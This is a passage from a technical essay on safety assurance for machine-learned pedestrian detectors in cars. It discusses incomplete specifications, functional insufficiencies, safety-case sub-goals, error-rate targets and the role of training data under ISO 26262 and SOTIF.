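This leaves a gap in the chain of requirements between safety goals about braking and obstacles and software requirements that describe a general-purpose learner. Much the same software requirements would apply to a network that sorts fruit. Only the tuning, which comes after engineers have written much of the software, makes the component specific to driving. Unit tests can show that "neurons behave like neurons", in the paper's phrase, but they provide no evidence that the car will brake at the right moment. Engineers can verify a system only for inputs where its specification defines an output, and a set of samples defines outputs only for the inputs it contains.

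Part 6 of ISO 26262 requires a unit's specification to describe its behaviour in as much detail as implementation needs. For a program, this comes close to requiring a complete specification, because a programmer who reaches an unspecified case has to write something and may notice the gap. Training a perception function, however, can finish even if nobody has considered a case such as people in wheelchairs.

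A complete specification can still be wrong. Spanfelner and colleagues cite a case that Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2009. An airbag's designers had represented an accident as acceleration beyond a threshold in a certain direction. A pothole produced the same acceleration, so the airbag opened, and an accident followed. The specification covered every input, and no implementation error caused the accident. But the designers had stated their faulty assumption as a rule, which a reviewer could have questioned.

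The 2012 paper's examples are airbags, vehicles and radar reflections, and it does not mention pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki added the pedestrian example when they cited the argument in 2018.

### Requirements inside the training data

In 2016, Koopman and Wagner described five areas in which autonomous vehicles are hard to test by the V model. No driver can take over when something goes wrong. The requirements are too complex to write out for every combination of road, weather and behaviour. Some algorithms are non-deterministic, so the same test may give different results when repeated. Others learn inductively, from examples. The car must also keep operating after a failure, at least until it reaches a safe place.

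Two of these areas, complex requirements and inductive learning, concern specification. Complex requirements are hard to specify because they cover so many situations. Inductive learning leaves the requirements implicit in the training data, so an engineer can no longer trace a test to a written requirement. For example, a reviewer who wants to know whether the detector should recognise someone in a wheelchair has to search the training images. If none of them shows a wheelchair user, the reviewer cannot tell whether the developers excluded wheelchair users deliberately or forgot them.

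Salay and Czarnecki do not accept the training set as a substitute for a specification because it contains a finite number of input-output pairs, whereas a specification can cover infinitely many. Training also fits the model to those pairs, so good results on them do not verify it. Since their impact score shows how much verification and testing depend on a specification, they look for a replacement.

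### Missing in practice or impossible in principle

Their report makes two different claims about the missing specification. It first says, cautiously, that perception "may not be completely specifiable". It later says that the task of detecting all pedestrians is not completely specifiable because the full set of necessary and sufficient conditions is unclear, but this supports only the practical claim that nobody has the list. Later still, it calls "leg" and "arm" unspecifiable concepts for which no complete definition exists, which is a claim that they cannot be specified even in principle. An assessor can tell the manufacturer to write a missing specification, but has to accept some other kind of evidence if a specification is impossible.

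To support the claim that perception functions lack a complete specification in principle, Salay and Czarnecki cite one psychology review, by Rouder and Ratcliff (2006), which compares rule-based theories of how people categorise things with theories based on remembered examples. But how people categorise things does not determine whether a definition exists. For example, most people probably recognise a triangle by its look, even though "triangle" has a complete definition.

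A manufacturer could also stipulate a definition, for example that a pedestrian is any person on or beside the road who is not riding in or on a vehicle, and that a wheelchair is not a vehicle. Some cases would be doubtful, such as a child on a toy scooter or someone pushing a bicycle, like the woman an Uber test car ran over in 2018. A committee could rule on these cases one at a time.

Such a definition is good enough for a requirements document, but a program that receives brightness values cannot use it. Gauerhof (2024), in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, quotes an annex to ISO 21448, according to which nobody can specify all the ways pedestrians appear in the data so that a rule-based algorithm would always recognise them. On this view, people may understand the category well enough but cannot write down how it translates into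 pixels.

No one knows how to specify a pedestrian in terms of pixels in a form that is both complete and short enough for a person to check. Salay and Czarnecki define a complete specification as one that admits exactly one output for each legal input. This is possible in principle, because a digital camera can produce only a finite number of images and a table could list the right answer for each. But a camera in one of Gauerhof's studies records 1280 by 960 pixels. With 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has almost three million digits, so nobody could write the table or learn anything from reading it.

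Some rows of the table would also have no right answer. A mannequin in a shop window and a customer standing still behind the glass can produce the same picture. Spanfelner and colleagues make this point with the dummy cars that engineers use in brake tests, which look like real cars to the sensor although hitting one does no damage. A different sensor may distinguish a particular pair, but the paper calls the weakness fundamental regardless of future sensors and computers, partly because automatic braking also depends on predictions. If the system waited until physics alone made a collision certain, it would have only a few hundred milliseconds left. Braking earlier requires assumptions about reaction times, tyres and what the other driver will do. This limit is one of principle, but it comes from missing information and would apply even if every object were perfectly defined.

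Developers can reduce the practical shortage by restricting where the car drives. In 2020, Gauerhof and researchers at the University of York limited a pedestrian detector for use at crossings to British roads in daylight, and assumed that people cross only at the crossing. These restrictions considerably shorten the list of situations, but the developers still have no description of what a person looks like in those that remain.

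### The strongest partial specification

Salay and Czarnecki ask for data set requirements and the strongest partial specification that developers can write, meaning the one that leaves as little as possible for machine learning to define. If the component is a function F from a set of inputs X to a set of outputs Y, a partial specification is a formal constraint on every pair (x, F(x)), including pairs that no data set contains.

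The general form uses a precondition and a postcondition. The sign ⊨ means "satisfies".

∀x ∈ X: x ⊨ pre ⇒ (x, F(x)) ⊨ post

If an input meets the precondition, the input and its output together must meet the postcondition. A partial specification must permit at least one output for every legal input, and it is complete if it permits exactly one output for each.

For a detector that answers only yes or no, developers can use sufficient and necessary conditions:

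Sufficient: x ⊨ C_suf ⇒ F(x) = yes

Necessary: F(x) = yes ⇒ x ⊨ C_nec

The report's sufficient condition for a pedestrian, Ped1, is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and in a standing posture. Its necessary condition, Ped2, is an object less than 8 feet (2.44 metres) tall. Anything that meets Ped1 must get a yes, and anything that fails Ped2 must get a no. Applied to five objects, the two conditions have these results:

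| Object | Meets Ped1? | Meets Ped2? | Permitted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult standing in full view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lamp post | No | No | No |
| Person in a wheelchair | No | Yes | Either |
| Waste bin | No | Yes | Either |
| Person on stilts, 9 feet tall | Yes | No | None |

The specification treats the wheelchair user and the waste bin alike, so a detector that misses every wheelchair user would comply with it. The two conditions contradict each other for the stilt walker, because Ped1 requires a yes and Ped2 forbids it. The formulas apply to every input, although Salay and Czarnecki say that both conditions hold only "with high likelihood". Developers would have to exclude stilt walkers in the precondition or weaken one of the conditions, and either change would leave more of the detector's behavior to be determined by training.

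A different kind of constraint describes how the output should respond when the input changes. An equivariant is a pair of functions, g on the inputs and g′ on the outputs, such that

F(g(x)) = g′(F(x)) for every x.

If a detector draws boxes around people, for example, shifting the image to the right should shift the boxes by the same amount. An invariant is the special case in which the output should stay the same:

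F(g(x)) = F(x) for every x.

In the report's example, moving the content of an image one pixel to the right should not change whether the detector finds a pedestrian. Other invariants can cover changes in snow, lighting, season and clutter. The postcondition of a complete specification would already imply these constraints, but they can add to a partial specification.

Testers can check an invariant without defining a pedestrian, by changing an image and comparing the detector's two answers. But a detector that always answers no satisfies every invariant. The words "for every x" are again a problem, because repeatedly shifting the image one pixel to the right eventually moves the pedestrian out of the frame, and the equation still requires a yes. Thickening snow can likewise hide the pedestrian. Developers therefore have to set a limit, which for snow means judging when a pedestrian is no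 longer recognisable.

Salay and Czarnecki also list looser kinds of prior knowledge. The known distribution of people's heights can show that a whole data set contains implausibly many tall people, although it cannot show that a single answer is wrong. An outline can describe the shapes that a pedestrian's image must fit. Context can also help, because a pedestrian should be within a certain distance of the road and not in a shop window.

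Two of the report's new requirements use the partial specification during development. Under MLMS2, developers choose a type of model with the specified properties built in, unless this conflicts with the rule on interpretability. Convolutional networks, for instance, process a shape in much the same way wherever it appears in the image. Under MLTR2, developers build the specification into training as far as possible, for example by adding a term to the loss function that penalises violations. Ideally, the trained model would then comply by construction. However, a penalty only makes violations less likely, and the report describes research on such methods as being in its infancy, so developers still have to check the finished model.

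### The grounding problem

To check Ped1 automatically, developers first have to write it in a formal language. Salay and Czarnecki do this in first-order logic:

Ped1(x) ≡ Object(x) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ x: Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

The formula describes an object that contains two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head, and whose legs, arms and torso are connected. It omits the standing posture and the head's connection to the body, but both omissions are easy to fix.

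The formula's deeper problem is that the input is an array of pixels, and the formula offers no way to tell which pixels form a leg. Legs look different in trousers, under a long coat or half behind a parked car. The formula therefore replaces one missing definition, of "pedestrian", with four, of leg, arm, torso and head. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem, after the question in cognitive science of how symbols become connected to things in the world.

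This problem affects Ped2 much less. With suitable sensors, a program can measure an object's height without knowing what the object is, and the report suggests a programmed fallback rule on that basis. But Ped2 rules out little more than tall objects such as lamp posts and lorries, and a program cannot check the other condition, which is the only one that describes a pedestrian in any detail.

In their report, Salay and Czarnecki try to solve this problem by changing the specification language. A deformable part model represents a body as a frame of connected parts that can move relative to each other, and software can fit it to an image. Researchers had already used it successfully to detect pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki are willing to call it a specification because people can interpret it, although they acknowledge that developers still train it partly from examples. In general, they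 ask that a specification be an abstraction of a large set of instances, have a formally defined meaning, let people understand the set's boundaries and let software draw inferences from it. But a deformable part model still depends on a finite set of examples, and the specification was supposed to make up for the limits of such a set.

In 2021, Schwalbe returned to body parts, this time studying how trained networks represent them. According to Gauerhof, Schwalbe found that the internal representation of a body part hardly depends on how large the person appears in the image. Assessors might use this to trace a requirement about legs to a representation in the network. Gauerhof cautions that the method can mislead if the parts are poorly defined or hidden, and hidden legs had already been a problem for the logical formula.

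### When to write a program instead

Developers can avoid the problem where they do not need a learned component. MLIN1, the decision gate that Salay and Czarnecki added to Clause 5, requires developers to assess whether a safety requirement needs machine learning or whether a program can acceptably implement it. If a program is acceptable, they must write one. The main criterion is whether they can fully specify the requirement.

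"Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" fails this test, but "Detect obstacles within 10 meters" passes it, according to the report, because a program can find obstacles from laser and radar measurements with ordinary signal processing. If one component has both tasks, developers should consider splitting it and programming the obstacle part. They may be able to drop the pedestrian requirement if its only purpose is to avoid hitting people, since a car that detects every obstacle also detects every pedestrian. But if the car cannot avoid hitting either a person or another object and has to hit one of them, it must identify which is the person. Elsewhere the report gives a more everyday reason to distinguish pedestrians, which is that the car should plan more cautiously around them because they move less predictably than objects that merely obey physical laws.

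Detecting obstacles is harder than the example suggests. Spanfelner and colleagues describe radar that may mistake a drinks can or a drain cover for a car because it cannot measure height. Detecting everything that reflects a signal protects the people in front of the car, but increases the risk that the car brakes unnecessarily and is hit from behind. The obstacle requirement is therefore stronger for the safety goal of protecting people ahead, but does not help with the safety goal of avoiding unnecessary braking. Salay and Czarnecki allow the substitution only if the function remains acceptable, which may be hard to achieve for an emergency brake.

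MLIN1 also includes no comparison of error rates. A team may be able to specify a task completely and still find that a trained model makes fewer mistakes than the best program the team can write. The word "acceptably" leaves some room to argue for the model, but the report does not explain how an assessor should weigh the lower error rate against the missing specification.

### Underspecification, semantic gap and deductive gap

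In *Structuring Validation Targets of a Machine Learning Function Applied to Automated Driving* (2018), Gauerhof, Munk and Burton, who all worked at Bosch, divide the problem into three parts and outline a safety case for a camera-based pedestrian detector. The firefighter example in the table is theirs, and the other two examples apply their definitions to the same detector.

| Term | Definition | Example |
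|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | The intended function is more diverse than its specification | Nobody mentions firefighters |
| Semantic gap | Developers rely on implicit knowledge to claim that they have met the safety goals | They take it for granted that their labelled images represent the people on the road |
| Deductive gap | Invalid assumptions at different levels of abstraction produce an unintended function | The network learns to respond to the zebra crossing |

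All three terms come from earlier work. Underspecification, credited to Koopman and Wagner, corresponds to the practical claim that the list of requirements is too short. ISO 21448:2022 has a similar category, insufficiency of specification.

The term "semantic gap" comes from Bergenhem, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles*. They were concerned that the tasks of automated vehicles are partly implicit, which makes it harder to argue in each phase of ISO 26262 that the requirements are complete and correct. They recommended more refinement steps and wanted the standard to prescribe them. Smaller steps help if engineers have been leaving too much unstated between levels, but one step must still go from written requirements to pixels, however many levels they add. Woodlief, in *Bridging the Semantic Gap between Autonomous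 Vehicle Requirements and Complex Sensor Data*, uses the term for that step. In this sense, the semantic gap is close to the grounding problem.

The 2018 paper attributes the deductive gap to a 2016 handbook chapter by Wilhelm, Ebel and Weitzel, whereas Gauerhof's thesis attributes it to Spanfelner and colleagues. Wilhelm and Ebel co-wrote both sources. The term's meaning has changed slightly. In 2012 it referred to problems in the knowledge that engineers use to refine a requirement. For a learned component, Gauerhof, Munk and Burton extend it to features that the network has learnt wrongly.

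The three problems are related. If the specification omits firefighters, the paper notes, the data set may omit them too, and the trained network may then fail to recognise one. The division is useful mainly for showing developers where to look for evidence. They address underspecification by analysing hazards and stating their assumptions about the environment, the semantic gap by describing the classes of pedestrian and the required accuracy of location, and the deductive gap by examining the data, the training and the learnt features. The paper acknowledges that it does not justify why closing these three gaps would be enough, and it does not evaluate its targets on a real detector. Most of the targets use the word "sufficient" or "sufficiently" without giving a threshold.

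The paper's requirements for the detector also use placeholders instead of numbers. The detector must recognise pedestrians at least X1 pixels high and X2 pixels wide, even if Y per cent of the person is hidden. It must produce fewer than W1 false alarms and fewer than W2 misses per 1,000 frames, and its boxes must deviate from the true position by less than C1 pixels vertically and C2 horizontally. Ped1 and Ped2 apply to each answer separately, whereas W1 and W2 limit errors over many frames. Developers can test such limits without defining a pedestrian by comparing the detector's answers with labels that people have assigned. The paper acknowledges that such labels are never perfect.

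A limit on the average allows the same failure as Ped1 and Ped2. If wheelchair users appear in very few frames, a detector could miss all of them and stay below W2. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton therefore require validation data with critical situations that seldom occur on the road and with enough variants of pedestrians, though someone still has to think of those variants.

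## Unsafe errors without a malfunction: functional insufficiencies

The variants that developers overlook can include pedestrians dressed to be seen. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three cars from the 2023 model year at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing a test track at night. When the dummy wore black clothes with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow down in any trial. Such strips help human drivers recognise a walking person, and road workers wear similar ones. The third car, a Subaru Forester, avoided the dummy in all but one of the study's trials.

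### How a detector can fail while every part works

Kidd and Spivey reported no defect in the Honda or the Mazda. They suggested that the hardware is insufficient or that the detection algorithms are too brittle to handle variations in how people look. The systems may have registered the bright strips as separate segments rather than as a human form. Because they tested whole cars, Kidd and Spivey could not determine which component was responsible.

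Suppose the system was a learned pedestrian detector. The camera records the strips accurately, the processor does every multiplication correctly, and the program applies exactly the weights that came out of training. For this image, those weights produce the answer "no pedestrian". A new camera or processor of the same type would not change that, and every other car with the same software would give the same answer to the same image.

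A self-test can find a corrupted memory cell because the stored value differs from the correct one, but it can't find a functional insufficiency, because the system still matches what the developers built. The detector's confidence score may not help either. Mohseni and colleagues note in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence when the input differs from the training data. They conclude that ISO 26262 cannot account for errors caused by a component's inability to comprehend its environment.

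### Perception as a simplified model of the world

In 2012, Spanfelner and colleagues traced such errors to the models on which driver assistance relies. A system reacts to a model's simplified description of the traffic. They called a model insufficient if it rests on assumptions that do not hold in every relevant situation. One example is the airbag designers' assumption that only an accident produces a certain acceleration.

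For airbags, accidents and harmless events overlap only in a narrow range of accelerations. Engineers set the threshold for opening the airbag within that range, and the ambiguity rarely matters in practice. Object recognition is more ambiguous. A detector typically calculates a score and reports a pedestrian if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold lets it find more real pedestrians but also causes more false alarms. Spanfelner and colleagues expected better sensors and tuning to improve this trade-off but never to remove it.

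Their argument shows that some errors will remain, but not that any particular error is unavoidable. The Subaru stopped for the dummy with reflective strips in all but one trial, so a car of that model year could usually handle such strips. Tests by the American motoring association AAA also suggest that many errors were avoidable. Pedestrian braking systems avoided none of the night-time impacts in 2019 and 60 per cent in 2025, according to *AAA*, a news item in AASHTO Journal. A manufacturer therefore cannot excuse a specific error by pointing out that all models are incomplete.

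Spanfelner and colleagues wanted the second edition of ISO 26262 to cover insufficient models. They argued that excluding insufficiencies would also mean excluding airbags and stability control, which rely on simplified models too, and would leave the standard largely useless. ISO covered the subject in a separate document on SOTIF. The objection still has some force, since a car may fail to detect a pedestrian because its camera is failing or because its model is weak even though the camera works, and it has to cope with both.

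### A safety case built on causes

Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017), in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, made functional insufficiencies the subject of an assurance case. Their example is a convolutional neural network that finds objects in camera images for a self-driving car's collision avoidance system. They expected the first production systems to use networks that developers train centrally before release. If each car kept learning on its own, the cars would diverge, and validation would be much harder.

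The top claim, G1, is that the residual risk from functional insufficiencies in the object detection function is acceptable. G1 does not cover hardware faults or programming errors, which need a separate argument, for instance under ISO 26262. Judging G1 requires knowing what the detector has to do, so the safety case attaches a definition of the detector's functional and performance requirements as context.

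These requirements form a contract in which the detector must deliver the specified performance as long as certain assumptions about the rest of the system hold. A1 concerns the car's surroundings, such as which types of object it meets and how often. A2 concerns the input, for example that the camera's resolution is high enough to detect a person at 100 metres. A3 is that the chosen type of network can meet the requirements, given the right settings and training data.

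To support G1, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann argue over the causes of functional insufficiencies, a strategy they label S1. Each of five sub-goals addresses one cause:

| Sub-goal | What developers must show | What could go wrong in a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| G2 | The environment is well defined and the training data reflect it | The data contain few children running into the road, because such scenes are rare and too dangerous to stage |
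| G3 | The function withstands distributional shift | People's appearance changes over the years |
| G4 | The function behaves uniformly across critical classes of situation | A change too small for a person to notice turns "pedestrian" into "no pedestrian" |
| G5 | The function withstands differences between the training platform and the car | The car filters images differently from the computers used in training |
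| G6 | The function withstands changes in the system around it | Another car model has its camera mounted higher |

G6 also applies to updates. A new version must safely handle every situation that the old one handled safely, even if the new version is better on average.

The inference from the five sub-goals to G1 is weak. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann took the causes from earlier research and offered the case as an illustration, without arguing that the list is complete. If there is a sixth cause, G2 to G6 may all hold while G1 is false. A3 leaves another gap. If the network is too small to tell a person in reflective strips from a row of road markers, better data would not help, and the failure would count as a false assumption, not an unmet sub-goal. The sub-goals also contain no numbers, so an assessor cannot combine them into an estimate of the residual risk.

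Developers can use the sub-goals to decide where to look for evidence, and Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann wanted several kinds for each sub-goal. One is a measure of the detector's uncertainty, which they divided into two types. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the observation, and more training data will not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model, and a high value for one class of input may indicate that the data or settings are inadequate. If a mannequin behind glass looks the same as a customer in a camera image, the uncertainty is aleatoric. The reflective strips seem more like an epistemic problem, because another car coped with them.

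### A requirement with numbers

Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann give a template for the performance requirements with four values to fill in: how far away the detector must be able to locate people (X1), how accurately it must determine their lateral position (X2), and how often it may miss a person (X3, the false negative rate) or report one who is not there (X4, the false positive rate). They supply no values but note that all four may depend on the car's speed or the time left before a collision. The values below are invented.

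Take a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Full braking begins half a second after the decision to brake and slows the car by 8 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

d = v·t + v² / (2a) = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / 16 ≈ 19 metres.

The detector processes 20 images per second, and the car brakes once the detector has reported a person in three images in a row.

| Parameter | Illustrative value | Reason |
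|---|---|---|
| X1, distance | 33 metres | Leaves one second, or 20 images, before the car is 19 metres away and must start to brake |
| X2, lateral accuracy | 0.3 metres | Separates a person in the car's path from one on the pavement |
| X3, false negative rate | 5 per cent of images with a person | Allows a miss in one image out of twenty |
| X4, false positive rate | 1 per 1,000 images | Limits needless braking |

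X1 depends strongly on speed. One assumption Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann mention is that the car can react in time to a person detected as close as 10 metres ahead. With the braking figures used here, that is true only up to about 33 km/h.

A false negative rate of 5 per cent can be harmless or disastrous, depending on how the misses are distributed. If each miss were independent of the others, the detector would produce three detections in a row in all but about one approach in ten million. Suppose instead that one pedestrian in twenty wears something that makes the detector miss them in every image, and that it detects everyone else in every image. The rate per image is still 5 per cent, but the car fails to brake for one pedestrian in twenty.

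The same applies to false alarms. The detector processes 72,000 images per hour, so X4 permits 72 false alarms per hour. If these are independent, three in a row will occur about once in 14,000 hours. But a poster of a person may stay in view for 30 images. If posters cause all the false alarms, the car will brake needlessly two or three times an hour.

So the template needs a further requirement on how errors cluster. G4, on uniform behaviour, is relevant but provides no measure. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann suggest checking whether an object persists from one image to the next. They expect this to help with errors that occur spontaneously in single images, but it would not help the pedestrian whom the detector misses every time.

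Developers also have to decide what counts as a miss before they can measure X3. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (2023) lists these decisions, including how people label the test images, how much of a person may be hidden, which area around the car is relevant to safety, and how closely a detection must match the labelled object. If one team counts a pedestrian behind a fence and another does not, the same detector will have two different false negative rates.

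### How much a test result proves

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, examined when a test result justifies a claim about performance on the road. They wrote the contract as a formula:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)) for every input i.

If an input i meets the assumptions A, the model's output M(i) must meet the guarantees G. Since a trained model will sometimes fail, they replaced this with a probability:

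P(G(i, M(i)) | A(i)) > contract performance.

In the pedestrian example, if G covered only missed people, an X3 of 5 per cent would correspond to a contract performance of 95 per cent. Developers cannot test every input, so they test a sample and compare the result with a measurement target. The result is useful only if a detector that reaches the target on the sample also fulfils its contract on the road.

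Burton and colleagues identify four claims that developers must support to show this. The sample must be able to reveal the relevant faults, and it must represent the inputs the car will encounter. The quantity measured must correlate with contract performance. Finally, developers must be able to extrapolate from the sample to the whole range of inputs, including those that would expose unknown causes of failure.

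An ordinary test set only partly supports these claims. Failures on it reveal weaknesses, but it probably shares biases with the training data, and it may match the usual mix of scenes while lacking the rare critical ones. Its size also limits how low an error rate it can demonstrate. If a detector makes no mistakes on 383 independent, representative images, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

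The Honda had already earned an "advanced" rating in a night-time test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), whose standard dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, according to the institute's news release *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). Kidd and Spivey warn that standardised dummies may encourage manufacturers to design their algorithms too narrowly.

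Burton and colleagues also tested how a network responds to partly hidden pedestrians. They trained SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, on CityPersons, a dataset of street scenes with labelled pedestrians. Such a network computes feature maps, which are grids of intermediate values that respond to particular patterns. The team looked for maps that responded to the lower half of the body, then masked that half of every detected pedestrian in 383 test images from Munich. The ten maps they report results for were active in 80 to 85 per cent of cases without the mask and in 5 to 25 per cent with it.

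They concluded that a test set can hide a systematic weakness, such as undue attention to the lower body, because it shows whether a prediction is right but not what caused it. The experiment supports this only weakly. The team had chosen these maps because they responded to the lower body, so hiding it would be expected to reduce their activity. They report no detection rate for the masked pedestrians, and in their sample image the network still detected a woman whose lower half they had hidden, although it also mistook a road sign for a person. The result gives developers a reason to test people standing behind parked cars, but it does not show how often the detector will miss them.

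Burton and colleagues assessed a method that checks whether small changes to an image can alter the network's answer. The search is exhaustive, but only around images that testers select, and it is unclear how the results relate to contract performance. They judged that each existing method provides evidence of limited value and recommended combining several. Combining methods strengthens the evidence only if they miss different errors. Two test sets from the same city, for example, would probably miss mostly the same ones.

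### Unfamiliar inputs and the SOTIF areas

Mohseni and colleagues connected unfamiliar inputs to SOTIF's scenario areas. They gave inputs outside the training distribution as an example of unsafe and unknown situations (area 3). Their example of unsafe and known situations (area 2) was inputs outside the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed the function. A manufacturer that excludes snow from this domain knows that snow may be dangerous, but it cannot exclude an object that nobody has thought of.

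These examples are reasonable, but the categories do not coincide. The training distribution is a property of the data, while the SOTIF areas depend on what developers know and on whether the car behaves hazardously. Four cases show the difference:

| Situation | Relation to the data or domain | SOTIF area |
|---|---|---|
| The detector recognises a person in a costume that no developer thought of | Outside the training distribution | 4, unknown and safe |
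| Developers know that the detector misses people on crutches because the data contain none | Outside the training distribution | 2, known and unsafe |
| The detector misses a person in ordinary clothes, and no test has revealed this | Inside the training distribution | 3, unknown and unsafe |
| The car recognises snow and refuses to switch on its automated driving function | Outside the operational design domain | 1, known and safe |

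Mohseni and colleagues also count rare objects that the model failed to learn as out-of-distribution inputs, even if the training set contained them. The connection between out-of-distribution and unsafe inputs is therefore partly true by definition.

They distinguish errors by where they occur. A detector might be wrong on 1 per cent of its training images, 3 per cent of its test images and 6 per cent of the images it processes on the road. Developers can measure the gap of two percentage points between training and test before release. The further gap of three points arises because the road differs from the test set, and more testing on similar images will not reveal it. Salay and colleagues noted in 2017 that even an accurate estimate of the true error rate applies to an infinite number of inputs, so the rate may differ over the finite number that a car encounters.

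### Faults, failures and error rates

The early papers disagree about how to classify a wrong output, and the classification affects what a team has to do after a failed test. If the output is like a software bug, the team has to remove its cause, but if it is like a random hardware failure, the team can count such errors and compare the total with a limit.

#### Distinctive faults but ordinary failures

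Salay and colleagues thought that learned components had distinctive faults but no new failure modes, and that ISO 26262's existing recommendations for analysing how faults lead to harmful failures therefore applied.

They were right that a single error has the same effect whether a programmer or a training process caused it, since the brake receives the same wrong signal. But they recognised only one failure mode, "an incorrect output", which is too coarse for the analysis of even a conventional program. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann distinguish missed objects, ghost objects, wrong classes and wrong positions. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian may hit that person, while one that detects a ghost object may brake and be hit from behind.

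Their account of faults is harder to defend. They write that these faults can only increase the component's error rate, but a trained model with no identifiable fault will usually still make some errors. They themselves tell designers to assume that the component will fail periodically. Calling the incomplete training set a fault would make every such component faulty from the start, because every practical training set for perception is incomplete. The concept of functional insufficiency avoids this difficulty because it covers causes of failure that are not departures from the design.

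#### Every failed test is serious

The reflective strips give a reason to treat each failed test as serious, as Salay and Czarnecki did in 2018 by analogy with software. The table gives the average reduction in speed with low beams, from the results that IIHS published:

| Street lighting | Honda, black clothes | Honda, white clothes | Honda, reflective strips | Mazda, black clothes | Mazda, white clothes | Mazda, reflective strips |
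|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 38% | 0% |
| 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 31% | 33% | 0% |
| 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 84% | 32% | 0% |

One failed trial with the strips would have been a clue to a class of failures, but a team that only added it to a total might have missed the pattern.

The analogy fails when the team tries to repair the detector, because retraining may cause new errors in other situations. G6 forbids such errors if the old version handled those situations safely. Salay and Czarnecki set a more modest aim elsewhere in their report. They say developers should reduce the error rate to an acceptable level on known examples and on new ones similar enough to be labelled automatically, and use the system's architecture to handle the remaining errors. The two positions are compatible if a team must investigate every failure but need not eliminate every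 one. The team would then need a reason for accepting the remaining failures, which the comparison with software does not provide.

#### Misclassifications as hardware failures

Participants in the Swedish workshops described in *Safely Entering the Deep* asked whether engineers could treat misclassifications as "hardware failures" and, if so, whether the target values in ISO 26262 would apply. They left both questions open. Spanfelner and colleagues had proposed in 2012 that manufacturers accept a quantified rate of errors from insufficient models, consistent with the treatment of hardware failures.

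Their procedure begins with a list of factors that impair the sensor. Engineers combine these factors in a test suite, leaving out sufficiently rare combinations, and measure how often the system reports an object that is not there. They then estimate how often the other conditions needed to violate the safety goal occur. For a radar that mistakes drinks cans for cars, this means estimating how often a can lies at the critical angle and distance while the car approaches at the critical speed. The result is a violation rate for the whole system, with a confidence level. Engineers compare this rate with an accepted rate and continue to monitor it after release. The tests must use the real output of the preceding subsystems, including its inaccuracies.

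This proposal allows for some remaining errors and gives an assessor a number to check. But leaving out rare combinations of factors is risky if one of them is especially dangerous. The list of factors may also be incomplete, since a factor such as reflective strips can enter the test suite only if someone thinks of it.

The comparison with hardware has a deeper weakness, because duplicating a network offers no protection. A second identical hardware unit helps because random failures usually strike different units at different times, but a second copy of the same network misses the same person in the same image. An overall rate also hides such repeated misses. The Honda hit the dummy in 84 per cent of its 55 trials overall, but in every trial in which the dummy wore reflective strips.

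The hardware targets would also be very difficult to verify. For ASIL D, Part 5 of ISO 26262 suggests fewer than one violation of a safety goal in 100 million hours of operation. A manufacturer would need about 300 million hours of test driving without a violation to demonstrate this with 95 per cent confidence. Hardware engineers can avoid such tests because they have failure rates for individual parts. Spanfelner and colleagues acknowledged that no commonly accepted data of this kind existed for functional errors.

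They also observed that whether an error counts as systematic depends on the point of view. A software designer would consider an implementation basically correct if it handles the sample data correctly. Judged against the safety goals, the same implementation has a systematic error, because the model or the samples are inadequate. The second view fits a trained detector better, since its errors are repeatable and every car with the same software shares them. Chance determines which scenes each car encounters. An error rate is therefore meaningful only for a particular detector on particular roads. The same detector may stay within its limit in one city and exceed it in another where more people work on the roads at night.

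## Training data as a source of requirements and of risk

Whether a detector recognises road workers at night depends largely on the images its developers chose for training. These images partly replace the written requirements used for ordinary software. In 2017 Salay and colleagues described how this could still fit into a safety process. A requirement such as "identify pedestrians" is abstract, but engineers can state it completely at that level and trace it to a hazard. They can also specify what the training, validation and test data must contain, and check the collected data against that specification. They cannot make the data complete, but they can use coverage as a substitute, as testers of ordinary software do.

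Under this arrangement, the requirements are in a document about the data rather than in the data themselves. If the document requires images of wheelchair users and the dataset has none, a reviewer knows that somebody made a mistake.

### Why fitting the data proves little

Salay and Czarnecki object that a training set is finite and that nobody can guarantee it represents the inputs the car will encounter. The first objection would not be decisive on its own, since every set of tests is finite too. Even a representative set contains few of the most dangerous situations, because these tend to be rare. If one image in 10,000 shows a child running into the road, a representative set of 100,000 images contains ten of them. A model that gets all ten wrong has an error rate only 0.01 percentage points higher than one that gets them all right, so correcting these errors hardly lowers the loss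 that training minimises.

Good results on the training images also do not verify the model. In verification, engineers compare a product with an independently written requirement, and a mismatch can reveal an error in either. Training adjusts the model until its answers agree with the labels. Salay and Czarnecki call the result "correct by construction", but only for the training images and only as far as the type of model and the learning algorithm allow. In the extreme case, a program that stored every training image with its label would make no mistakes on those images but have no basis for answering on any others. If the labellers never marked anyone on a kick scooter as a pedestrian, a model that fit the labels perfectly would reproduce their mistake.

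### Risk and epistemic uncertainty

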